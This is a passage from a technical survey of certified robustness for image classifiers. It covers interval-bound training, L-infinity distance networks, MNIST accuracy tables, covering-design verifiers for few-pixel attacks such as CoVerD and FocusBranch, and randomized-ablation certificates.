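The parameters λ and ω control the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues lowered ω in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the interval term weakened. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but dropped sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

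The gains over interval training are largest for small changes to photographs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP raised clean accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82% and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 48.51% to 54.28% but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.41%. Ordinary training of the same network gives 91.27% clean accuracy, much higher than either method at either ε.

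### Networks built from L-infinity distances

Another way to make proofs easy is to change the units themselves. In an *L-infinity-distance network*, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2021, each unit compares its inputs $v$ with a list of weights $w$ and outputs the largest difference plus a constant:

$$u(v) = \max_i |v_i - w_i| + b.$$

If no input to a unit moves by more than ε, none of the differences between its inputs and weights can change by more than ε, so neither can its output, which depends only on the largest difference. For example, a unit with weights (0.2, 0.6), no constant, and inputs (0.5, 0.5) has differences of 0.3 and 0.1, so it outputs 0.3. If both inputs may move by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.2 and 0.4. The same limit holds through every later layer, so each final score changes by at most ε. In the worst case, the correct score falls by ε and a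 rival's rises by ε, which lowers the margin by 2ε. A margin above 2ε therefore certifies the prediction. At ε = 0.3, it is enough to run the network once and find a margin above 0.6.

These networks can also, in principle, certify every image in a well-separated training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* with a two-layer network that has one hidden unit per training image and scores each class by minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. If every two images with different labels differ by more than 2r in some pixel, each training image has a margin above 2r and a certificate at ε = r. They cite a measured r of 0.369 for MNIST. By contrast, Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds cannot certify any conventional network perfectly on a certain set of three separated points. The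 distance-net construction guarantees nothing about new digits, whose margins may be small or negative.

Finding good weights by training is harder. A unit's output depends only on the input that differs most from its weight, so the gradient reaches only one weight per unit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in a full pass through the training images. They therefore started with a smoother distance, $(\sum_i |v_i - w_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with p = 8, gradually raised p to 1,000, and used the true maximum only at the end.

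The best MNIST result in that first paper is 93.09% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3, with 98.56% clean accuracy. It comes from a distance network with two conventional layers on top that produce the scores, so the proof uses interval bounds for those two layers. The pure distance network reached 92.64% certified accuracy and 98.54% clean accuracy.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the smoothing. With p = 8, a change of ε in the image can move the scores of their six-layer CIFAR-10 network by up to 568ε, so early in training a margin above 2ε does not prove that an image is robust. The original loss rewarded margins only up to a fixed target, and even with a target of five times 2ε, only 1.62% of the training images had reached it by the end. Their new loss starts as cross-entropy, which rewards wider margins without limit, and gradually shifts to a loss that rewards correctly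 classified images only up to a fixed margin. With it, pure distance networks certified 97.95% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 (98.93% clean accuracy) and 93.20% at ε = 0.3 (98.56% clean accuracy). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. SortNet, a later network whose scores also cannot move by more than ε, reached 40.39% in the same setting, still well above AD-CERT's 35.84%.

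### The MNIST figures at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3

All figures in the table are percentages of the 10,000 test images. The 2024 rows come from Mao and colleagues, who retrained older methods under equal conditions and published the results at a conference in 2025. They list adversarial training as about 0% certified, based on the ten images that MN-BaB could not settle. The 2026 row comes from Melis and colleagues, who used the same software library and network design but verified with α,β-CROWN. Rows marked "history" are former records or milestones.

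| Method | Year | ε = 0.1: clean | under attack | certified | ε = 0.3: clean | under attack | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, early version (history) | 2020 | – | – | – | 97.88 | 93.22 | 91.79 |
| Distance network, first version (history) | 2021 | 98.66 | 97.79 | 97.70 | 98.54 | 94.71 | 92.64 |
| Distance network with conventional top layers (history) | 2021 | – | – | – | 98.56 | 95.28 | 93.09 |
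| Distance network, new loss (history) | 2021 | 98.93 | 98.03 | 97.95 | 98.56 | 94.73 | 93.20 |
| SortNet (history) | 2022 | 99.01 | – | 98.14 | 98.46 | – | 93.40 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 2024 | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| Adversarial training, EDAC | 2024 | 99.58 | 98.95 | about 0 | 99.51 | 95.02 | about 0 |
| Interval training | 2024 | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
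| CROWN-IBP | 2024 | 98.94 | 98.23 | 98.21 | 98.48 | 94.29 | 93.90 |
| SABR | 2024 | 99.08 | 98.47 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 94.46 | 93.68 |
| TAPS | 2024 | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| STAPS | 2024 | 99.11 | 98.50 | 98.47 | 98.74 | 94.36 | 93.64 |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |

The rows use different attacks, from 20 steps of PGD for the first distance networks to AutoAttack for AD-CERT, so small differences in those columns mean little. Interval training at ε = 0.1 leaves only one test image undecided.

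AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at both perturbation sizes, but it certifies only one more image than TAPS at ε = 0.1 and three more at ε = 0.3. Better tuning has mattered more than new algorithms. In the original papers, the best newer method reached 93.62% at ε = 0.3, against 93.10% for interval training. When Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods equally and corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the layers, interval training gained 0.70 points and the newer method's lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where interval training still gave some of the best available combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

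The figures probably also somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches and chose settings on a separate fifth of the training images instead, every method did worse on the test images.

The failures are mostly on the same digits, whatever the method. At ε = 0.3, all six certified networks from 2024 had a certificate for 9,180 of the test images, and none had one for 452. Mao and colleagues calculate that if the networks had failed independently, all six would have had a certificate for about 6,816 images, and every image would have had at least one. They infer that some digits are intrinsically hard to certify and suggest training on the easy ones first.

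### What certified training costs

Training a network for certification lowers its clean accuracy on MNIST only slightly. AD-CERT's network is 0.22 points less accurate than its adversarially trained teacher at ε = 0.1, and 0.58 points less at ε = 0.3. The effect on robust accuracy is harder to establish, because nobody knows the true robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified and adversarial training by attacking networks of both kinds with a computationally intensive version of AutoAttack. Their certified methods were interval training, Shi's faster version of it, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, a tight linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter. They trained each network for the kind and size of change used in its test. Each pair below gives an MNIST network's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under attack.

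| Permitted change | Adversarial training | COAP | Fast interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 99.2%; 97.9% | 99.0%; 97.4% | 99.1%; 98.3% |
| L-infinity, 0.2 | 99.2%; 95.5% | 97.4%; 93.4% | 99.0%; 96.8% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 99.2%; 90.5% | 89.0%; 77.6% | 98.5%; 94.2% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 99.2%; 67.9% | 26.3%; 19.4% | 97.6%; 89.6% |
| L2, 0.75 | 99.4%; 96.5% | 97.0%; 90.0% | 94.7%; 87.6% |
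| L2, 1.25 | 99.5%; 90.8% | 92.6%; 69.8% | 34.8%; 27.6% |

Against L2 changes, adversarial training does best on both measures, as it does in most of the study's tests on photographs. The main exception is whole-image attacks on MNIST, where fast interval training has the best accuracy under attack at every ε and leads by more than 20 points at ε = 0.4. This is probably because a whole-image attacker can push units that depend on different pixels to their worst values simultaneously, as interval bounds assume. An L2 attacker has to share one budget among all the pixels, so the same bounds are much too pessimistic.

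The exception at ε = 0.1 depends on the quality of the adversarial training. The adversarially trained network in that study scored 97.9% under attack, but Mao and colleagues' network scored 98.97%, about 0.4 points above the best certified network in the MNIST comparison. At ε = 0.3, most of the certified networks are more accurate under attack than the PGD-trained network, but not more accurate than the EDAC-trained one. AD-CERT has 93.98% certified accuracy and EDAC has 95.02% accuracy under attack, so AD-CERT's true robust accuracy on these test images is at most 1.04 points lower than EDAC's, and may not be lower at all.

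To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied the size of the change, its alignment with the *signal*, and the distance between the classes. The signal direction for an image is the shortest path to the decision boundary of the best possible robust classifier. To control alignment, they drew $J$ random perpendicular directions and let the attacker move the image by up to ε along any one of them. Increasing $J$ makes it more likely that one direction points roughly along the signal, while ε stays the same. They searched along each direction to find the worst case, so the results do not depend on the strength of a general attack.

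The MNIST test used an ε of 20, measured as L2 length. Although this is large, a step of 20 in a random direction typically moves the image only about 0.7 along any particular signal, because a random direction among 784 pixels is almost at right angles to that signal. COAP had lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training, and both gaps grew with the number of directions. They also grew with ε when the attacker could use any L2 change.

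That test used artificial data, with one class on an inner sphere and the other on an outer sphere, because the distance between classes cannot be adjusted in real digits. Moving the spheres closer widened the gap to as much as 30 percentage points in clean accuracy and 35 in accuracy under attack.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute all three effects to unstable units, whose number rose together with the gap. When a network has many unstable units, the enlarged set of images that the bounds allow can cross the correct boundary, and training then pushes the network's boundary away from the correct one. On MNIST, the number of unstable units rose with both ε and the number of directions. The researchers could not vary the number of unstable units without changing anything else, so this evidence is only correlational.

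## Proofs for a trained network when only some pixels may change

Verifiers for whole-image attacks, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, also work when the attacker can change only a fixed set S of pixels, because the reachable images still form a box. Each pixel in S can take any value in the range the attacker is allowed, such as 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its original value. Proving robustness is much harder when the attacker can look at the image before choosing k pixels, because the proof must cover every possible choice.

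### A set of pixels named in advance

In the two-pixel network from earlier, the margin is 0.3 minus the absolute difference between the pixels. Both pixels start at 0.5. If both may change by 0.1, the lowest margin is 0.1. If only pixel 1 may change by 0.1, the lowest margin is 0.2, and linear relaxation proves this exact bound. If pixel 1 may take any value from 0 to 1, the difference can reach 0.5 and the margin can fall to −0.2, so no certificate exists.

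When the pixels in S have the full range, enlarging S affects a proof much as raising ε does in the whole-image attack, by making more units unstable. The input of a first-layer unit can change by at most the sum of $|w_i|$ over the pixels in S. In the whole-image attack, the limit is ε times the sum over all 784 pixels. If a unit's weights are all the same size, the two limits are about equal for 78 pixels in S and ε = 0.1.

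When S is very small, a verifier can also split the pixel ranges themselves. Halving the range of each of five pixels gives only 32 boxes. Wang and colleagues designed ReluVal for aircraft networks that also have five inputs.

In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) measured how often such proofs succeed on one MNIST digit. They used a fully connected network trained on PGD attacks and GPUPoly, a verifier that runs linear relaxation on graphics processors. They drew random sets of pixels and let every pixel in a set take any value from 0 to 1. GPUPoly proved the digit robust for 94.05% of the sets with 34 pixels and 65.85% of the sets with 41 pixels, taking 16 to 17 milliseconds per set.

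These percentages are lower limits on the share of sets that are safe, because GPUPoly's bounds may be too loose to prove the remaining sets safe. They also describe random sets, whose pixels tend to be scattered over the image. An attacker could pick 34 pixels along the digit's stroke, which might do far more damage.

### Covering every choice with a few large sets

To certify a digit against changes to any k pixels, a verifier could check each set of k pixels separately. That takes 784 checks for k = 1, about 307,000 for k = 2, about 80 million for k = 3, $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ for k = 4 and $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ for k = 5. At 16 milliseconds per check, k = 5 would take one graphics processor more than 1,200 years.

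The verifier can avoid this by proving robustness for sets of more than k pixels. A proof that no change to 34 particular pixels alters a digit's classification also covers all 278,256 sets of five pixels among them. The verifier therefore needs a collection of large sets, called blocks, such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a *covering design*.

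The *Fano plane* is a small example. It covers every pair of seven pixels with seven blocks of three:

{3,6,7}, {2,5,6}, {1,4,6}, {3,4,5}, {1,2,3}, {2,4,7}, {1,5,7}.

There are 21 pairs, and each lies in exactly one block. If a verifier proves the image robust for all seven blocks, the image is certified for k = 2 after seven checks instead of 21. If the proof for {3,6,7} fails, the image may still be robust for every pair in that block, because the failed proof let all three pixels change at once. The verifier can then check {3,6}, {3,7} and {6,7} separately, which makes ten checks in total.

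Calzone, a 2023 verifier from the same research group, applies this idea to whole digits:

1. Draw random sets of each size up to 99 pixels and run GPUPoly on them, to estimate how often it succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these estimates to choose the block sizes that should give the shortest total running time.
3. Take a covering design with the chosen block size and run GPUPoly on every block.
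4. If the proof for a block fails and the block has more than k pixels, replace it with smaller blocks that cover all its sets of k pixels.
5. If the proof fails for a block of exactly k pixels, give it to an exact mixed-integer solver. If the solver finds a misclassified image, stop with a counterexample.
6. When no blocks remain, return a certificate.

Calzone is sound and complete because every set of k pixels either lies inside a block proved robust or is checked by the exact solver. Its weakness is that it needs many blocks. Nobody knows the smallest possible covering for most combinations of image size, block size and k. On average, Calzone's coverings for MNIST were about four times as large as the best known general lower bound for k = 4, and more than eight times for k = 5. At k = 5, it often failed to finish within five hours.

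### How CoVerD makes the coverings smaller

Shapira and colleagues built CoVerD to replace Calzone's first and largest covering. Finite geometry provides very small coverings, such as the Fano plane, but only for certain numbers of points, and none fits 784 pixels. Even when the number of points matches an image, the blocks may be the wrong size. For example, with 364 pixels and k = 5, the only suitable geometry has blocks of 121 pixels, a third of the image, and proofs for blocks that large would mostly fail.

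CoVerD therefore starts with a geometry that has more points than the image has pixels. It assigns the 784 pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes all the other points from the blocks. Every set of k pixels is still inside some block. For example, keeping only points 1 to 4 of the Fano plane leaves the blocks {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, along with three single-point blocks that the verifier can ignore. The first four blocks still cover all six pairs of the remaining points.

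After the deletion, the blocks have different sizes. If the geometry has $N$ points and blocks of size $B$, and the image has $n$ pixels, the average block size is

$$\mu = \frac{nB}{N},$$

and the variance is at most μ. Shapira and colleagues proved that neither the average nor the variance depends on which points are kept. CoVerD can therefore estimate the running time of each candidate covering without constructing it. This matters because the coverings are huge. Storing one of the geometries used in the experiments would have taken 124 gigabytes, so CoVerD generates its blocks one at a time and keeps only the pixels it needs.

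Blocks of unequal size can also cover more sets of pixels than equal blocks with the same total size. Two blocks of 34 pixels together contain 92,752 sets of four, while a block of 40 and a block of 28 contain 111,865. CoVerD's coverings can therefore use fewer blocks than any covering with equal blocks of about the same average size. On average, the number of blocks was 8% below the general lower bound for equal blocks at k = 4 and 15% below it at k = 5.

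For the digit in the block-size test, at k = 4, CoVerD compared 50 candidate coverings. Two of them show the trade-off:

| | Smaller blocks | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average block size | 34.1 pixels | 41.3 pixels |
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| GPUPoly's success rate near that size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Predicted running time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

There are fewer than half as many of the larger blocks, but more of them would fail and need splitting. CoVerD chose the smaller blocks and certified the digit in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It ran GPUPoly 659,326 times, or about once for every 24,000 sets of four pixels. It never had to split a block below eight pixels, so it never used the exact solver.

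On digits that were robust, CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone at k = 3, 2.8 times at k = 4 and 5.1 times at k = 5. In harder tests at k = 5 and k = 6, it settled 73% of the cases within five hours each. Some of the certificates for k = 6 took less than 42 minutes. Images that were not robust took much less time, because one counterexample ends the search.

The amount of work depended heavily on the network's design. At k = 4, certifying a digit took an average of 3.5 million GPUPoly runs on the fully connected network, but about 172,000 on a small convolutional network that was also trained on PGD attacks.

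### The convex hull of the few-pixel set

CoVerD's proof for a block of 34 pixels has to allow all 34 to change at once, even if the attacker can change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this unnecessary requirement by working out how to apply linear bounds directly to the set of images that an attacker can produce by changing only a few pixels.

An ordinary box cannot describe that set. Any single pixel may go from 0 to 1, so the smallest box that contains all the reachable images is $[0,1]^{784}$, which contains every possible digit. The smallest convex set is much smaller. To describe it, let $\delta_i$ be the fraction of its available room that pixel $i$ has used:

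$$\delta_i = \frac{x'_i - x_i}{1 - x_i} \ \text{ if the pixel gets brighter}, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{x_i} \ \text{ if it gets darker},$$

and $\delta_i = 0$ if it stays the same. A pixel that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has used half its room. The theorem states that the convex hull of the few-pixel set is

$$\Big\{\, x' \in [0,1]^{784} : \sum_i \delta_i \le k \,\Big\}.$$

This set is the intersection of the box of all images with a shape that resembles an L1 ball but is stretched differently along each pixel's axis.

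The proof shows that the set and the hull contain each other. An image with at most k changed pixels has at most k fractions above zero, and none exceeds 1, so their sum is at most k and the image is in the set. The set is convex, so it also contains all mixtures of such images. Conversely, every corner of the set is an image with at most k changed pixels. A closed, bounded convex set consists of the mixtures of its corners, so this one lies within the hull.

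In the earlier three-pixel image with every pixel at 0.5, an attacker who may change one pixel cannot reach (0.75, 0.75, 0.5). But that point is in the convex hull of the images the attacker can reach, because two pixels have each moved half of the way to their maximum of 1, and these fractions sum to 1. A linear bound for k = 1 must therefore hold at that point too.

For a digit whose pixels are all black or white, $\delta_i$ is the size of the change to pixel $i$, and the hull contains every image whose total change is at most k. A certificate for five pixels that comes from linear bounds alone, without splitting, therefore also covers a change of 5/784, or about 0.006, to every pixel. But if a network withstands large changes to any five pixels and fails when an attacker spreads the same total over many pixels, linear bounds cannot certify it for k = 5 until the verifier splits the problem.

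### A bound from the k largest contributions

A linear function's minimum over the hull is simple to compute. As with a linear classifier, the verifier subtracts the k largest single-pixel contributions. It does this for the linear bounds on every unit of the network. Other researchers used this method in 2020 for grey images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to other pixel ranges and to colour images, where each pixel's contribution is the sum over its colour channels.

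Their worked example has three pixels that range from −1 to 1, an original image at (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and an attacker who may change two pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use a network with two hidden units,

$$n_1 = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 7x_3, \qquad n_2 = -4x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3,$$

and the output

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2) + 8.$$

The aim is to prove that the output never falls below 0. In this example, the linear relaxation replaces the first ReLU with its lowest possible value, 0. The lower bound on the output is then 8 minus the largest possible value of $n_2$.

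On the original image $n_2$ is 3.15. Moving pixel 1 to −1 adds 2.8, moving pixel 2 to 1 adds 2, and moving pixel 3 to 1 adds 1.05. The three ways of describing the attack combine these contributions differently:

| Set used for the bound | Largest $n_2$ | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The box: all three contributions | 3.15 + 5.85 = 9 | −1 |
| The stretched L1 body alone: twice the largest | 3.15 + 5.6 = 8.75 | −0.75 |
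| The hull: the two largest | 3.15 + 4.8 = 7.95 | 0.05 |

Only the hull gives a proof. Its bound is exact, because the output is 0.05 when pixels 1 and 2 move to −1 and 1. A tighter relaxation could not give a proof over the box, because the box contains (−1, 1, 0.714), where the output is about −0.14. The attacker cannot reach that image because it changes all three pixels.

The L1 body fails because it contains impossible images. It allows the attacker to use both changes on pixel 1, which would move that pixel to −1.7. In high dimensions, the body has almost the same volume as the hull, but a linear function reaches its extreme values at corners, and the body's corners extend far beyond the box of all permitted values. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested random sets of up to 200 pixels, the body produced fewer proofs than the box for k above 4, even though the box has a much larger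 volume when the sets are large.

### What the bounds prove by themselves

With the exact hull, a verifier can try to certify a digit in one step, without any blocks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this at k = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and compared the results with exact answers from Calzone. At k = 1, Calzone needs to consider only 784 pixel sets for each MNIST digit.

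| Images | Network | Correct | Robust for k = 1 | Proved by bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, PGD-trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 83 | 75 | 0 |
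| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD-trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Almost all digits are settled for the fully connected network, but none of the 94 robust digits for the largest network is proved robust. The low counts for the convolutional networks are therefore mostly due to failed proofs. The number of possible pixel choices is only part of the difficulty. Even at k = 1, where there are very few choices, letting one pixel vary over its full range can make the bounds on a deep network too loose.

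The new bound is more useful inside CoVerD, where it lets GPUPoly verify a block with any k of its pixels changing, rather than all of them. On random sets of pixels, this never lowered GPUPoly's success rate, and it helped most when k was small or the set was large. CoVerD can therefore start with fewer, larger blocks.

In tests with eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image, the new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on the images it certified, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These ratios leave out images on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images both versions settled within minutes.

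### Two ways to split the problem in FocusBranch

A CoVerD block contains all the pixels that may change. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, also handles cases in which only some of the changes must be inside the block. It divides the few-pixel set into *nodes*. A node consists of a focus set $S$ and a level $\ell$, and it allows at most $k - \ell$ changed pixels outside $S$, so an attacker who changes $k$ pixels must change at least $\ell$ in $S$.

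At level 0 with an empty focus set, the node is the whole few-pixel set. At level k, no pixel outside $S$ may change, so the node is one of CoVerD's blocks. The levels between 0 and k are new.

To bound a linear function over a node, FocusBranch adds up the $\ell$ largest contributions from pixels in $S$, then the $k - \ell$ largest from all the remaining pixels. Suppose an image has eight pixels, k is 4, and the pixels could lower a linear bound on the margin by these amounts:

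| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the linear bound is 2.6 on the original image and the four largest losses add up to 2.8, the bound can fall to −0.2, which proves nothing. For the node with focus set {1,3,7,8} and level 2, at least two changes must come from the focus set, where the largest losses are 0.4 and 0.3. The other two changes can cause losses of 0.9 and 0.8. The total loss is therefore at most 2.4, so the bound stays at 0.2 or above and the node is safe.

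When a proof fails, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways. If the focus set has more than $\ell$ pixels, it uses a covering design, as CoVerD does, but the new blocks have to cover every set of $\ell$ pixels rather than every set of k. For example, it can split the node with focus set {1,3,7,8} and level 2 into nodes with focus sets {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, all at level 2. Every pair from the original four pixels is in at least one of these sets.

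If the focus set has exactly $\ell$ pixels, FocusBranch adds a pixel and raises the level by one. For example, the node {1,3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. Once a focus set has k pixels and the level is k, the node cannot be split further, so FocusBranch uses an exact mixed-integer solver.

Adding pixels one by one can save a lot of work. For a digit image, the first split of the empty set gives 784 nodes with one pixel each. If the node for pixel 100 is safe, then every permitted change that includes pixel 100 is safe, so FocusBranch can drop all larger nodes that contain that pixel. If 40 of the 784 proofs fail, only the 780 pairs made from those 40 pixels still need checking, instead of about 307,000 pairs.

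But proofs at low levels are hard because most of the changes may still be anywhere in the image. FocusBranch therefore tests sample nodes at every level and starts at the level with the shortest predicted running time. It often started at a low level on the fully connected networks, but almost always at level k on the convolutional networks. At level k, it works like CoVerD with the new bound.

Deng and colleagues explain this by noting that each unit in an early convolutional layer depends on a small window of pixels, so only a few pixels have contributions above zero. If even one pixel anywhere in the image may change, it could be the one with the largest contribution, which makes the bound nearly as loose as if the whole window could change.

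FocusBranch certifies more digits with both kinds of split than with either alone. On one fully connected network at k = 5, it certified 61 of the 70 digits for which no attack was known, compared with 56 when it could only split focus sets and 49 when it could only add pixels.

### Results for three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with 100 images for most of them. They first ran σ-zero, the sparse attack by Cinà and colleagues, on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks to remove images that were already known to be fragile. Eleven of the networks have results for every k from 3 to 6. Nine of these classify MNIST and two classify Fashion-MNIST, and together they classified 1,058 images correctly:

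| k | Successful attack known | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

At k = 3, every case is settled, so the robust accuracy of these networks on the test images is known exactly. At k = 6, more than a quarter of the cases are undecided. The time limit was 30 minutes per image on four graphics processors, so a longer limit might settle some of them. For some images, FocusBranch produces both a certificate for k pixels and a counterexample with k + 1 pixels changed, which gives the exact number of pixel changes the classifier can withstand.

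At k = 5, FocusBranch certified 641 of the 740 images without a known attack. Under the same time limit, the earlier verifiers certified far fewer:

| Verifier | Fully connected networks (421 images) | Convolutional networks (319 images) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| CoVerD with the k-largest bound | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |

FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds to produce a certificate on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones. The earlier verifiers would probably certify more with the five hours per image that their developers allowed.

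Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many nodes at once on each graphics processor, which the earlier programs do not do. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single graphics processor with all parallel work switched off, mostly at k = 5 and k = 6. FocusBranch certified 432 images, and CoVerD with the new bound certified 352. FocusBranch certified more images on fully connected networks (292 against 197) but fewer on convolutional networks (140 against 155). Its new kinds of node therefore account for much of the gain on fully connected networks, while the gain on convolutional networks comes mainly from parallel processing.

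Small differences in these counts mean little. On one network at k = 5, FocusBranch produced 15 certificates in the single-processor test and its rival produced 18. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings, the counts were 18 and 12. Both programs plan their splits from measured running times, so slight variations in timing can change the plan.

An exact mixed-integer solver without any of these splitting methods did fairly well on the fully connected networks, certifying 1,245 images over all four values of k, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. It certified none on convolutional networks.

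Deng and colleagues left out another program, auto_LiRPA, because it certified some images that they had successfully attacked within the same limit. The mathematical method is sound, but the program's code for few-pixel attacks assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Some of the tested networks rescale their inputs to a different range, so the program underestimated what an attacker could do.

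### Networks trained for few-pixel certificates

Five of the 13 networks were trained with auto_LiRPA's certified-training recipe, adapted to few-pixel attacks. The recipe works only for fully connected networks. One of the five started as the PGD-trained fully connected network from the CoVerD experiments, so it can be compared directly before and after retraining. In each pair below, the first number is how many of 100 digits have no known attack, and the second is how many FocusBranch certified.

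| k | PGD-trained network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91; 91 | 89; 89 |
| 4 | 82; 81 | 80; 80 |
| 5 | 68; 47 | 70; 61 |
| 6 | 59; 13 | 60; 29 |

Retraining hardly changed the number of digits that attacks could break. At k = 3, where the results are exact, the retrained network was robust on two fewer digits. But at k = 5 and k = 6, FocusBranch certified many more digits after retraining. On this network, certified training mainly made robustness easier to prove, with little sign that it made the network more robust.

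Larger networks and colour images remain difficult even at the smallest k tested. The largest MNIST network has 34,688 units, about eight times as many as the next largest. Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten digits at k = 3, with a one-hour limit for each. FocusBranch certified eight of the nine digits that the network classified correctly, in an average of 13 minutes. On CIFAR-10, it certified four of five candidate photographs at k = 3. Each colour pixel has three values, so an attacker who changes three pixels controls nine inputs.

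## Guarantees from classifiers designed to limit the influence of a few pixels

FocusBranch and similar verifiers analyze ordinary networks without modifying them, but FocusBranch leaves more than a quarter of the images undecided when six pixels can change. Another approach is to build a classifier in which each pixel can affect only a small part of the evidence. Robustness can then be certified by counting how much of the evidence k pixels can affect, without analyzing the network's inner units.

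### Voting over random selections of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019) proposed such a classifier in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. To classify a 784-pixel image of a digit, it makes thousands of copies, each of which keeps m randomly chosen pixels and marks the other 784 − m as missing. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the classifier returns the most common label.

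Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is the same copy that the original digit would have produced, so the network gives it the same label. Only copies with at least one altered pixel can change their vote. Of the $\binom{784}{m}$ ways to choose the pixels to keep, $\binom{784-k}{m}$ avoid every altered pixel, so the share of copies that the attacker can influence is

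$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{784-k}{m}}{\binom{784}{m}}.$$

No class can gain or lose more than this share of the vote. If the correct class has a share $p$ over all possible copies of the original digit, it keeps at least $p - \Delta$ after the attack. It is therefore sure to win if

$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For m = 45 and k = 8, the fraction in the formula is

$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \cdots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.622,$$

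so Δ is about 0.378 and the correct class needs more than 87.8% of the vote. For nine pixels it needs 91.4%, and for eleven it needs 98.0%. At twelve pixels Δ exceeds one half, so this condition gives no certificate even if the network labels every copy correctly.

The argument makes no assumption about the new pixel values or the design of the network. It can also use the runner-up's share, $p_2$. The correct class loses at most Δ and the runner-up gains at most Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough for a certificate. With 85% for the correct class and 5% for the runner-up, the lead of 0.80 exceeds 2Δ = 0.757, so the digit is certified for eight pixels even though it fails the simpler condition.

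*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a slightly sharpened form of the runner-up condition is the best possible using only the vote shares. If the attacker may change one more pixel than this condition allows, some network with the same shares would lose its lead or tie. A larger certificate would require information about the particular network.

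### How many pixels each copy should keep

A copy with few pixels is unlikely to contain an altered one, but is also hard to classify. Levine and Feizi tested values of m from 5 to 100 on MNIST. Their median certificate is the largest k for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. The last column in the table gives the largest k that a unanimous vote could certify, calculated from the formula for Δ.

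| Pixels kept (m) | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Limit for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
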